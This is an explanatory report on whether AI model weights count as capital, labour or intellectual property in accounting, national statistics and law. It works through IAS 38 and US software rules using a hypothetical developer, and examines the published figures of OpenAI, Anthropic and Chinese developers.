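# Model Weights as Capital, Labour or Intellectual Property in Accounting and Law

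## What model weights are and what each label would mean

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Large models have billions or trillions of them. Developers spend roughly what a factory costs to find good values for the weights, which are stored in a computer file that anyone who has it can copy in a few hours.

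Accountants, tax officials and judges work with older categories, such as machines, software, inventions and employees. Weights resemble several of these. They help produce other things month after month, as a machine does, but they are also information, like a formula. And the AI agents that run on them (models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision) do work that firms used to pay people for. The category affects when a developer pays tax, how profitable it looks, whether it can stop a rival who gets hold of the file, and who compensates a person the model harms.

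### What a training run uses and leaves behind

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is an exception. It describes six models and links to almost everything that went into them. The largest model's weights encoded nothing useful at first. In pre-training, the model predicted the next token (a small unit of text) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, while an algorithm adjusted the weights to improve the predictions. Mid-training did the same with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. In post-training, the model attempted tasks such as searching and using tools, a program scored each attempt, and the algorithm adjusted the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.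 This stage produced five specialist versions. The team merged them into a single set of weights, which took a few minutes, and then did a last round of training on worked examples.

The finished file holds about 379 billion numbers at two bytes each, or 758 gigabytes. For the six models together, the team also released 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. So a developer finishes training with several things it might call an asset.

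In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of developing four well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent, research staff (including their share awards) for 29 to 49 per cent, and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. The breakdown has no separate item for data. The hardware figure covers the chips' depreciation, not their full purchase price. The chips behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run used up only about $40 million in chip value and energy, because the chips were then used for other work. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year as better chips come out.

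The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research computing with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. They put the final runs' share at about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but the pattern held for both OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese firms. Widely quoted figures can leave out even more. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier note that DeepSeek-V3's $6 million budget excludes the computing behind a stronger model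 that helped to train it. The cost of a set of weights therefore depends on how much of the earlier work is counted.

### Copying the file and running it

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Downloading the weights takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and Moonshot still has its own copy. Economists call goods like this nonrival because many people can use them at once without leaving less for others, as with a recipe but not a loaf of bread.

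Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on a linked system of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Just holding the file in memory would take a dozen of the chips that the K2-Horizon team used. Chip capacity used for one customer's request is unavailable for another's, so computing time is rival even though the weights are not. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, recounts that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions that month because it was short of computing power.

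Willison found seven companies offering K3 on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Free copying of the weights had not made the service cheaper. We would expect this if chips were the scarce input, but first-day prices may also just follow Moonshot's list prices.

A developer can offer hosted access, selling a service while keeping the weights file, or release open weights, publishing the file for anyone to download, usually under a licence. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in a 2024 report that a developer that publishes weights can no longer withdraw access or see what users do with them, and that users can strip out safeguards with further training. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party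 controls. But NTIA saw some remaining leverage over the largest models, because people who run them tend to need commercial data centres, which can receive legal demands.

Publishing weights does not end legal claims over them either. K3's licence requires a business that hosts models for others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, passes $20 million in twelve months. Weights can be nonrival without being open to all. A hosted model's weights are as easy to copy as K3's, but the developer keeps others out by keeping the file secret.

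### Weights, code, chips and agents

"The model" in a contract or news report can refer to the weights, the code, the chips or an agent. The weights are the learned numbers. The code is the program that loads them and does the arithmetic. The chips are physical objects that somebody owns and can resell. An agent consists of weights running on chips, inside further software that supplies tools and instructions and feeds the results of each step back in as input. Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish an AI model, such as GPT-4o, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4o.

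An agent can combine one company's weights with another's software and a third's chips, for a customer who owns none of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists scores for the same weights in two agent programs on the company's own coding test. They scored 72.9 with Moonshot's Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code, which belongs to its competitor Anthropic. One file of weights can also support many agents at once. In a demonstration in its launch post, Moonshot had more than 20 K3 agents work together on a single analysis of gravitational waves.

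### Three labels in three professions

Economists call something capital if people made it and then use it for some time to produce other things, as with a lathe or a bridge. Its legal form doesn't matter. For example, the 2008 international rules for national accounts count software and the results of research as fixed capital, under the heading "intellectual property products". Weights fit this usage fairly well if they stay in service long enough, but a better model may replace them within months.

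Accountants use "capital" differently from economists. A company's capital is the money its owners have put in or left in. To capitalise a cost is to record it as an asset and charge it against profit over later periods, while to expense it is to charge all of it in the period when the company incurs it. The yearly charge is called depreciation for a physical asset and amortisation for an intangible (non-physical) one. Something economists would call capital can be missing from the balance sheet because it fails the accounting standards' tests for recording an asset. Lawyers use "capital" less outside company and tax statutes, and speak instead of property, a right that holds against people in general and not just against the other party to a contract.

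Economists define labour as human effort in production, with wages as its price. Accountants treat it as a payroll cost, which a company normally expenses. The exception relevant to model weights is that the wages of people who build an asset can become part of that asset's recorded cost. Lawyers look at the working relationship. An employee is a person who works under someone else's direction by contract, which brings minimum wages, payroll taxes and vicarious liability (liability for harm done by someone acting on one's behalf). A model is not a person in law, so it cannot enter such a contract, even if it does much of an employee's job.

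Lawyers treat intellectual property as a set of separate rights (patents, copyright, trade marks, trade secrets), each with its own conditions, none of which is met by high cost or high value alone. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes copyright as covering only the code of a machine-learning system and suggests that weights might qualify as confidential information. Economists see these rights as a way to make nonrival information excludable so that inventors can recover their costs. Accountants care most about whether a company bought the right or developed it. A patent bought for $5 million goes on the balance sheet at $5 million, while the same patent from the company's own laboratory may appear at little more than the legal fees.

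California's frontier AI act of 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not settle whether model weights are property, because its definitions serve other purposes. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts. It defines property as "tangible or intangible property" in order to measure damage, and it requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

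The labels can overlap. A patent is property in law and capital in economics, and it takes labour to produce. An automatic lift does the work of a lift operator, but its owner does not record it as a labour expense. Economists call a worker's skills human capital, although an employer cannot own them. A firm that pays by the token for hosted access to a model usually records the purchase of a service, as it does with electricity, rather than an asset or wages.

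To show the consequences of each label, the entries below give common default rules in rich countries for a machine, an employee, and a patent or trade secret. There are many exceptions, especially in tax.

| Question | Capital (a machine) | Labour (an employee) | Intellectual property (a patent or trade secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company deduct the cost? | Over several years, unless the tax code allows a faster write-off | At once, unless the work builds an asset | Over several years if bought; if made in-house, research rules decide |
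| What appears on the balance sheet? | The purchase cost, less depreciation | Nothing | The price if bought; often little if made in-house |
| Who may exclude copiers? | The owner controls the object but cannot, on that ground alone, stop others building one like it | Nobody: skills leave with the worker, subject to duties of confidence | The holder of the right, within its limits |
| Who pays for harm? | A careless user, or the maker of a defective machine | The employer, for acts in the course of the job | Whoever uses or sells the thing; holding the right is not normally enough |

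### An invented developer

Suppose a developer named Quillmere, the running example, spends $100 million in one year on a training run. It pays $60 million to rent chips, including electricity, $30 million for staff and $10 million for data. The split between computing and staff is within the ranges Cottier and colleagues found, and the data figure is an assumption. This is a large run, but the largest now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the estimates in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The $100 million excludes earlier experiments. At the shares Denain and Wu report, a developer that spent $60 million on computing for a final run would spend between $265 million and $625 million on research computing in total.

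Quillmere ends the year with an 800-gigabyte file, which it keeps on its own servers and sells access to. It has spent the same cash however its accountants classify the file, but its reported profit will differ. If they treat the file like a machine with a four-year life, the $100 million spent on the training run becomes an asset and profit falls by $25 million a year. If they treat the run like a year's wages, profit falls by $100 million immediately and no asset appears on the balance sheet.

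If an engineer leaves with a copy of the file, Quillmere still has its weights and can serve every customer it had before. Its complaint would therefore most likely rest on a right in the information or a promise the engineer made, since it hasn't been deprived of the weights. If an insurer uses a Quillmere agent to handle claims and the agent wrongly rejects some, the insurer would be responsible if the agent were treated like a human clerk, but Quillmere might be responsible if the agent were treated like a defective machine.

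### What kinds of evidence there are

The text of a standard or statute is the firmest guide to what companies must do under each label, but it often leaves room for judgement. Published accounts show how companies have exercised that judgement, though not all firms publish accounts, and those that do rarely report each model separately. Court rulings show how a rule applies to actual facts, but they depend heavily on those facts, and judges have rarely ruled on weights as such.

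Economic models can show what would follow from a policy such as a tax on machines under stated assumptions, but changing an assumption can reverse the answer. Natural experiments, in which a rule changed for some firms or places and not others, are better evidence of cause and effect. Most of them concern factories, software and ordinary business secrets, so applying them to AI requires arguing that weights are similar in the relevant way. Reported leaks, thefts and licensing deals involve weights directly, but they show only that such events can happen and are a poor guide to how often, since companies have reasons to keep quiet about their losses.

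## When accounting standards let a trained model count as an asset

Accounting standards determine whether Quillmere records its $100 million training run as an asset, like a machine, or as an expense, like a year's wages. A company may record something it has made as an asset only if the spending passes certain tests, and most of the cost of a large training run fails them. The result depends on how sure the company could be of success when it spent the money, and hardly at all on how valuable the weights turn out to be.

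### Identifiable, controlled and useful

Companies in Europe and much of the rest of the world follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its standard for intangible assets, *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (IAS 38), defines an asset as a resource that a company controls and expects to benefit from. An intangible asset must also be identifiable.

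A resource is identifiable if the company could separate it from the rest of the business and sell, license or rent it, whether or not it plans to. A resource that arises from a contract or other legal right also qualifies. Weights easily meet this condition because a developer can copy the file to a buyer. The condition excludes goodwill, the general worth of a business, because a company cannot sell it separately from the business.

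Control means the power to obtain an asset's benefits and to keep others from them. It normally comes from legally enforceable rights, including employees' duty of confidentiality, but IAS 38 allows control by other means. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and binds its staff to secrecy probably controls them. It usually doesn't control the skills of the engineers who trained the model, because they can leave. A developer that publishes its weights for any use gives up most of its control. Moonshot's licence for K3 is a harder case, because Moonshot can restrict large hosting businesses but not most other users.

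The economic benefits of a trained model can be revenue or savings. They must be probable, and the company must be able to measure the model's cost reliably. If these were the only conditions, many developers could record their weights as assets.

### Research, development and the six tests

IAS 38 has stricter rules for things a company makes itself. The company must divide the project into research and development phases and expense all research spending. Research includes looking for new knowledge and choosing among possible designs. Development includes building and testing the chosen design before commercial use. If the company cannot tell the two phases apart, it must treat all the spending as research.

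Small experiments to choose a model's design are plainly research. The final run looks more like development, since the team has settled on a design and is building it. But developers also use that run to find out what the model can do, and may change the data or settings along the way. In the K2-Horizon project, an accountant would have to decide which of the 58 logged training runs were research.

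Even in the development phase, a company must record an asset only if it can demonstrate all six conditions in paragraph 57 of the standard. The table applies them to Quillmere's run and to a small, hypothetical fine-tuning job, in which Quillmere spends $200,000 on a short round of further training to adapt its finished model to the narrower task of reading insurance claims.

| What the company must demonstrate | The $100 million training run | The $200,000 fine-tuning job |
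|---|---|---|
| Finishing the asset is technically feasible | Doubtful until late in the run | Usually clear, if the method has worked before |
| It intends to finish the asset and use or sell it | Yes, although developers abandon disappointing runs | Yes |
| It is able to use or sell the asset | Probably, unless safety tests hold up the release | Yes |
| How the asset will bring probable benefits | Uncertain, since a rival may release a better model first | Clear, if an insurer has ordered it |
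| It has the money and other resources to finish | Depends on funding and the supply of chips | Yes |
| It can measure the spending reliably | Easy for rented chips, harder for staff who also do research | Yes, with basic records of time and computing |

Technical feasibility is probably the biggest obstacle for the large run. A developer could argue that it can predict fairly well how much a bigger run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text. But customers pay for a model that can do particular tasks, and developers are worse at predicting whether it will be able to do them. The expected benefits are also hard to demonstrate when a competitor's next model could take the customers.

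A company may include in the asset only the costs it incurs from the date it first meets all the tests, and it may never add spending that it has already expensed. In an example in IAS 38, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process during a year and meets the tests on 1 December. It records the 100 it spent in December as an asset, and the other 900 stays an expense. Suppose Quillmere meets the tests when pre-training ends and the model does well on trial tasks, with $15 million of post-training still to pay for. It records an asset of $15 million and expenses the other $85 million, even if the whole $100 million turns out to have been well spent.

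The fine-tuning job could still fail to qualify as an asset because IAS 38 treats most later spending on an existing intangible asset as upkeep, which a company must expense. Quillmere would have a better case if it sold the claims model as a separate product.

The accounting changes again if the insurer does the fine-tuning. In 2019 the IASB's interpretations committee concluded that a customer with only a right to use software on a supplier's servers receives a service, not an asset. In 2021 it added that a customer who pays to customise such software often has no asset either, because the supplier still controls it. So an insurer that fine-tunes a model through a developer's hosted service would usually expense the cost. If it downloaded open weights and fine-tuned them on its own machines, it might have an asset.

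### Two US rules for one file

US companies follow the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which publishes them in numbered topics of its Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). Under ASC 730, the general rule for research and development, companies expense the costs of both, except for things with an alternative future use. A developer that buys chips for research can therefore still record them as assets.

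Software has separate rules, which depend on how customers get the software. ASC 985-20 covers software that a company plans to sell, lease or license. ASC 350-40 covers internal-use software, such as a company's payroll system, and software that a company runs on its own servers and offers to customers as a service. *Software data costs* (2026), guidance from the accounting firm KPMG, puts some popular generative AI applications in this group, so even a chatbot with millions of users can be "internal-use" software.

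FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (ASU 2025-06) restates the test that separates internal-use software from software to be sold, leased or marketed, which is covered by ASC 985-20. Hosted software falls under ASC 985-20 only if the customer has a contractual right to take possession of it at any time during the hosting period without a significant penalty, and can feasibly run it on its own hardware or hire an unrelated company to host it.

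The same 800-gigabyte file can fall under either ASC 350-40 or ASC 985-20. Quillmere applies ASC 350-40 if it only sells access, and ASC 985-20 if it plans to license the weights to banks that will run them on their own servers. A model like K3, which customers can use online or download, would probably fall under ASC 985-20 if its developer reported under US rules, because customers can take the weights elsewhere. Weights that a developer gives away with no commercial plan don't fit either rule neatly.

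Under ASC 985-20, a company expenses all costs until it establishes technological feasibility, then capitalises costs until the product's general release. Feasibility means the company has done the planning, design, coding and testing needed to show that the product will meet its specifications. The company needs either a detailed program design or a working model as evidence. Companies that build software in repeated cycles rarely write a detailed design, so they wait for a working model. With AI, the working model is more or less the trained weights, so the company has already spent most of the money before it can start capitalising costs.

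The version of ASC 350-40 that many companies still use divides a project into a preliminary stage, an application development stage and an operating stage, and companies capitalise most of what they spend in the middle stage. This let companies that host their software capitalise more than companies that sell similar software under licence. People FASB consulted said that many investors didn't know the two kinds of company were subject to different rules.

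### The 2025 amendment

ASU 2025-06 removes the three stages because software teams increasingly plan, build and test in overlapping cycles. Under the update, a company starts capitalising costs once management has authorised the project and committed the money, and it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended.

A company cannot meet the second condition while "significant development uncertainty" remains. This uncertainty exists if the software has novel, unique or unproven functions whose problems the company hasn't resolved through coding and testing. It also exists if the company hasn't settled the software's main requirements, or keeps substantially revising them.

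FASB illustrates the effect with a company developing novel software. Management approves the budget on 1 February of the first year. The company resolves the uncertainty on 1 March two years later and finishes substantially all testing on 1 April, when capitalisation must stop, so it capitalises one month of costs from a 26-month project. FASB acknowledged that companies might expense most of the cost of novel hosted software under the new rule, and considered that reasonable.

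Quillmere probably couldn't capitalise much of the cost of its run either, because it can't resolve the doubts about a new model's abilities until it has trained and tested it, and by then the period for capitalising is nearly over. The claims model is more likely to qualify because its functions are well understood and the insurer's order settles the requirements. Quillmere could start capitalising that model's costs once it approved the budget.

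The amendment takes effect for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, which for most companies means 2028. Companies may adopt it earlier, so two developers with identical projects can currently apply different tests.

Some commenters on the draft asked FASB to clarify how the rules apply to training an AI model. FASB declined, saying the question went beyond the limited changes it was making. The word "training" is one source of confusion. ASC 350-40 requires companies to expense "training costs", but most of its text comes from a statement issued in 1998, when the phrase would have meant teaching staff to use new software. KPMG's guidance treats AI training as part of software development, which seems the better reading.

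### Data and computing costs

US rules contain no specific guidance on data either. An earlier FASB task force considered how to account for database content but reached no consensus, so KPMG applies the general rules on intangible assets. A company generally expenses the cost of data it gathers itself but can capitalise data it licenses from someone else.

Suppose Quillmere licensed its $10 million of data for three years and will use it to train several models. It records the licence as a separate asset and amortises it. None of that amortisation goes into the cost of a hosted model, because ASC 350-40 excludes indirect costs. If the data is useful only for one hosted model, Quillmere expenses what it pays before the project meets the tests for capitalising and adds what it pays afterwards to the model's cost.

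If Quillmere rents computing capacity solely for one hosted model, the rent is a direct cost, which it could capitalise if the project met the tests. If a cluster also serves customers and runs experiments, the model's share of the bill is normally an indirect cost, which Quillmere must expense. For a model that it plans to license out, ASC 985-20 lets it include indirect costs once the model is technologically feasible. IAS 38 allows only directly attributable costs, but these can include the amortisation of licences used to make the asset.

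When a company retrains a hosted model that is already on sale, KPMG's reading is that it can capitalise the data costs if the retraining gives the model new abilities, but must expense them if the retraining only keeps the model up to date. A single retraining run could easily do both, so the company has to judge how to treat the costs.

### Useful life, write-downs and revaluation

A company that records weights as an asset must estimate how long they will be useful. Under IAS 38, it must consider factors such as obsolescence and what competitors are likely to do. Software often has a short useful life, but the company may not choose an unrealistically short one out of caution. It must review its estimate at least once a year. If Quillmere expects its $15 million asset to last 18 months, it charges $10 million in the first full year.

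IAS 38 also allows a company to measure an asset's useful life in units of output, which a developer might want to count in tokens. Weights don't wear out with use, and their commercial life usually ends when a better model appears, so amortisation by time seems more natural unless the developer can show that use tracks the loss of value.

If an asset loses value faster than expected, the company must recognise an impairment, under IAS 36 in the international rules. The company compares the recorded amount with the recoverable amount, which is the higher of the asset's sale price less selling costs and the present value of what the company expects to earn from using it. Weights earn nothing without chips and supporting software, so the test will usually cover a group of assets that bring in money together. An obsolete model could then escape a write-down because the rest of the group is profitable.

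US rules are stricter about old models in one respect. Under ASC 350-40, a company that replaces internal-use software, such as a hosted model, must expense the old software's remaining cost when the new software is ready for use. The company must also presume that unfinished software is worth nothing once the project no longer meets the conditions for capitalising. It can rebut that presumption, but the developer of an abandoned training run would find this difficult.

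Upward adjustments are much rarer. IAS 38 lets a company revalue an intangible asset only by using prices from an active market, and it rules out such a market for patents and trade marks because each one is unique. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, because developers negotiate licences privately and the price of one model is a poor guide to the price of another. A company also cannot use revaluation to recognise an asset it never recorded. US rules don't allow upward revaluation of these assets at all.

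### The same weights, built or bought

Suppose a larger company buys the whole of Quillmere, and its valuers put the weights at $250 million. Under IAS 38 the buyer records them at that fair value, separately from goodwill, although Quillmere's own balance sheet showed $15 million at most. The buyer would do the same if Quillmere had never recorded the weights. A half-finished training run can also count as an asset if it is identifiable, but the buyer must apply the ordinary tests to anything it spends on finishing the run.

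The IASB justifies this by treating benefits as probable and value as reliably measurable whenever a company acquires an identifiable intangible asset along with a business. It considers the benefits probable because fair value already reflects the chance of failure.

This is convincing when a company buys a single licence, because buyer and seller have agreed a price for it. It is less convincing when a company buys a whole business. A valuer estimated the $250 million figure for Quillmere's weights, probably from forecasts of future sales, and nobody negotiated it. Such forecasts would have done little to help Quillmere record the weights on its own balance sheet. But an outside party did pay for the business as a whole, which limits how far off the valuer's estimate can be.

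After the purchase, the buyer amortises $250 million against its profits, while a competitor that built an equally good model has few such charges because it has already expensed most of the cost. An investor comparing the two in later years would find the competitor more profitable, even if both had spent the same.

### National accounts

Statisticians who measure a country's output treat weights more like machines. They follow the System of National Accounts. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted a new edition without a vote in June 2025, in its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). National offices aim to switch to the new edition around 2029 or 2030.

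The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which maintains the System of National Accounts, endorsed a guidance note on AI for this edition. The note, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, classifies AI as computer software, a produced asset, and recommends showing it as a separate line within software. If a company builds AI for its own use, statisticians value it at an estimated market price or, failing that, at what it cost to produce. They don't apply tests like the six in IAS 38.

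Strassner, in *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, slides for the International Monetary Fund, describes a separate new asset category of "data and databases" for data that its owner uses in production for more than a year. The guidance note recommends leaving the cost of making training data out of the value of AI that a company builds for itself, so that statisticians don't count the data twice. According to the note, this AI won't be fully comparable with AI that a company sells, because the sale price will often include the cost of training data.

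If Quillmere had assembled its own data and used both the data and the weights for more than a year, statisticians would record about $90 million of investment in software and $10 million in data. Its company accounts might show $15 million or nothing. Weights that a developer retires within a year are harder to classify, since a fixed asset is normally one that a producer uses for more than a year.

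Whether a trained model counts as an asset affects measured growth, because investment counts towards gross domestic product and the inputs that a company uses up do not. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a paper by researchers at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimates that counting the data companies produce for themselves as investment would raise measured US growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024. The estimates are experimental and cover data, not model weights.

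The two systems agree about most customers. Under the guidance note, a company that pays regularly to use AI without a long-term contract is buying a service. A customer has an asset only if it expects to use its copy in production for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership.

### Whether companies should record more

The IASB is reconsidering IAS 38. Its *Exploring user information needs* lists making the standard suit newer types of intangibles as one aim. On 19 November 2026, 12 of the IASB's 13 members agreed to begin a targeted review of the rules on when companies record intangible assets, and also to work on better disclosure. The IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026) page lists deciding the project's direction as the next milestone, so any change to the rules is some way off.

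One argument for change is that the present rules leave too much to judgement. In *Potential changes to some aspects of the definition and recognition requirements* (2026), the IASB's staff research for the project, a few accounting firms reported that larger companies tend to expense all their software development while smaller ones capitalise as much as they can. Many of the people consulted thought the split between research and development no longer matched how companies build software, but others wanted to keep it for drug research and similar projects.

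Another argument is that balance sheets omit too much. WIPO put investment in intangibles across 29 economies at more than $10 trillion in 2025, according to The Standard's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level*. But that figure includes brands and organisational know-how, which are much harder to separate from a business than a file of weights is.

Investors mostly opposed capitalising more software costs when FASB consulted them. They wanted to compare profits across companies, and they distrusted how much judgement capitalising involves. Some regarded spending on software for sale as a recurring cost of staying in business. Many would use figures on capitalised costs to count those costs as current-year expenses instead. Companies objected to having to track costs and to the risk of recording assets that they would soon have to write off. But FASB also rejected a rule to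 expense all software costs, partly because the people it consulted agreed that these costs become an asset at some point.

The difference between expensing and capitalising weights depends on how fast training spending is growing. Suppose each of Quillmere's models earns money for one year after training. If Quillmere spends $100 million on training every year, its yearly charge is $100 million under either method after the first year. If it spends $100 million this year and $300 million next year, the charges are $100 million and $300 million under expensing, but zero and $100 million under full capitalisation. Capitalising matches costs better with the resulting sales, but it also makes the company look profitable while its spending keeps rising, and any failed model then causes a sudden loss.

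Better disclosure would help investors, though it would not settle this dispute. IAS 38 requires a company to report its total research and development expense for the year. It encourages but does not require the company to describe significant assets that it controls but has not recorded. A developer that expenses its training runs can therefore report a single research total without disclosing what it spent on the models it still sells.

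## What AI developers' published accounts show

OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to expense nearly all their training costs, so models that bring in billions of dollars a year add little to their recorded assets. The evidence comes from OpenAI's leaked audited statements and the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Some Chinese developers also publish accounts, and one, iFlytek, capitalises part of its development spending.

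### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI is not publicly listed and does not publish accounts. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron published the main figures from its audited statements in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, treats the figures as reported rather than filed. That caution seems right, since only a small group can check the accompanying notes.

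| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The figures Zitron published leave little doubt that OpenAI generally expenses its training costs, though they don't include its accounting policies or a useful life for a model. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, charged it $17.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of this as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, which covers serving customers. Zitron believes the research and development figure is mostly the cost of training. If OpenAI had capitalised that cost, most of the $10.59 billion would have gone on the balance sheet instead of into the year's expenses.

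OpenAI would have reported a very large operating loss under any plausible reading of the rules on capitalisation. Capitalising the whole $10.59 billion Microsoft charge would have halved the loss, to about $10.3 billion, but companies must expense experiments, and final runs are a small part of research computing. Applying the lowest and highest of Denain and Wu's shares for final runs, 10 and 23 per cent, to the charge gives $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion, which would cut the loss by 5 to 12 per cent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because much of a run's cost comes too early to capitalise and amortisation of earlier models would offset some of the gain.

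### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's industry code as 7372, prepackaged software. The code does not affect the company's accounting, and it is a slightly odd fit because Anthropic mainly sells hosted access, and US rules usually treat hosted software as internal-use software.

OpenAI sorts its costs by purpose, while Anthropic sorts them by type. Anthropic's largest line, "compute and infrastructure", combines training, experiments and serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on this line in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. A year earlier, it had spent $2.3 billion on compute, against revenue of $1.2 billion. In November Anthropic added third-quarter figures, which Rijo's *Anthropic swings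 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) describes in detail.

| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Training must make up much of the compute line. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that less than a third of its first-half compute bill went on serving customers and most of it went on research and development. Anthropic therefore charged more than $4.5 billion of research computing against profit in six months. It may have capitalised some software costs, but it plainly expensed most of its training spending.

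The split resembles OpenAI's, where about 35 per cent of Microsoft's charges were classed as cost of revenue and 62 per cent as research. Both splits depend on how the companies themselves allocate costs, since the same chip can be used to train models and to serve customers.

*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter, about a sixth of its compute bill, including $1.1 billion in share-based pay. Staff made up a larger share of the cost of the earlier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so spending seems to have shifted towards chips. However, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's cover the whole company and include the cost of serving customers.

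The third-quarter loss also shows a problem with valuing weights at cost. Anthropic bought about half of that quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A developer could train the same model twice, once under each kind of contract, and get equally good weights at quite different costs. If it capitalised both sets at cost, it would record the one trained under short-term commitments as the more valuable asset.

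For questions about training, the companies' operating profit is a better guide than their headline losses, which include losses on convertible notes and similar contracts. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that such contracts accounted for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026. They give investors a claim on shares, which became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Accounting rules required Anthropic to record that increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. OpenAI had a $41.55 billion loss of the same kind in 2025.

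### Developers under international and Chinese rules

MiniMax and Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, report under international standards, so the six tests in IAS 38 apply to their training runs. Denain and Wu's estimates of the two companies' final runs give a rough upper limit on how much research computing each could capitalise. To capitalise more, a company would have to persuade its auditors that experiments on earlier designs counted as development, not research.

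iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition, capitalises part of its development spending. Chinese standards draw the same line between research and development as IAS 38. iFlytek sells products for schools, hospitals and offices, and a company adapting an established speech system for a new customer can probably show feasibility and demand earlier than one training a frontier model. Its accounts are therefore weak evidence that a developer like OpenAI could do the same.

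To compare iFlytek with OpenAI, an analyst has to undo the capitalisation of development spending. Suppose a company spends 1,000 million yuan on development, capitalises 400 million of it and charges 100 million of amortisation on earlier projects. It reports a cost of 700 million. The analyst adds back the 400 million and subtracts the 100 million to recover the 1,000 million spent. Translated Chinese accounts also often give figures in tens of thousands of yuan, and mistaking these for millions overstates them a hundredfold.

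### Amodei's example

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer can report growing losses while every model it makes is profitable. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model, which earns $200 million the next year. In that second year, the company spends $1 billion training another model. That model earns $2 billion in the third year, when the company spends $10 billion on the next one.

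The table shows yearly profit under three treatments. It assumes that amortisation starts the year after training, when the model goes on sale, and that the company has no other costs.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Spending on training | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Profit if the company expenses training | −100 | −800 | −8,000 |
| Profit if it amortises over one year | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
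| Profit if it amortises over two years | 0 | 150 | 1,450 |
| Weights on the balance sheet, one-year life | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Weights on the balance sheet, two-year life | 100 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

By the end of the third year, the company has paid out $8.9 billion more than it has received, whichever row is used. With a one-year life, for example, it has reported $1.1 billion of total profit and has yet to expense a $10 billion asset. Capitalising gives a fair account of the first two models, but it also moves the main uncertainty, whether the $10 billion model will pay for itself, out of the profit figure and into an asset whose value nobody has tested in the market.

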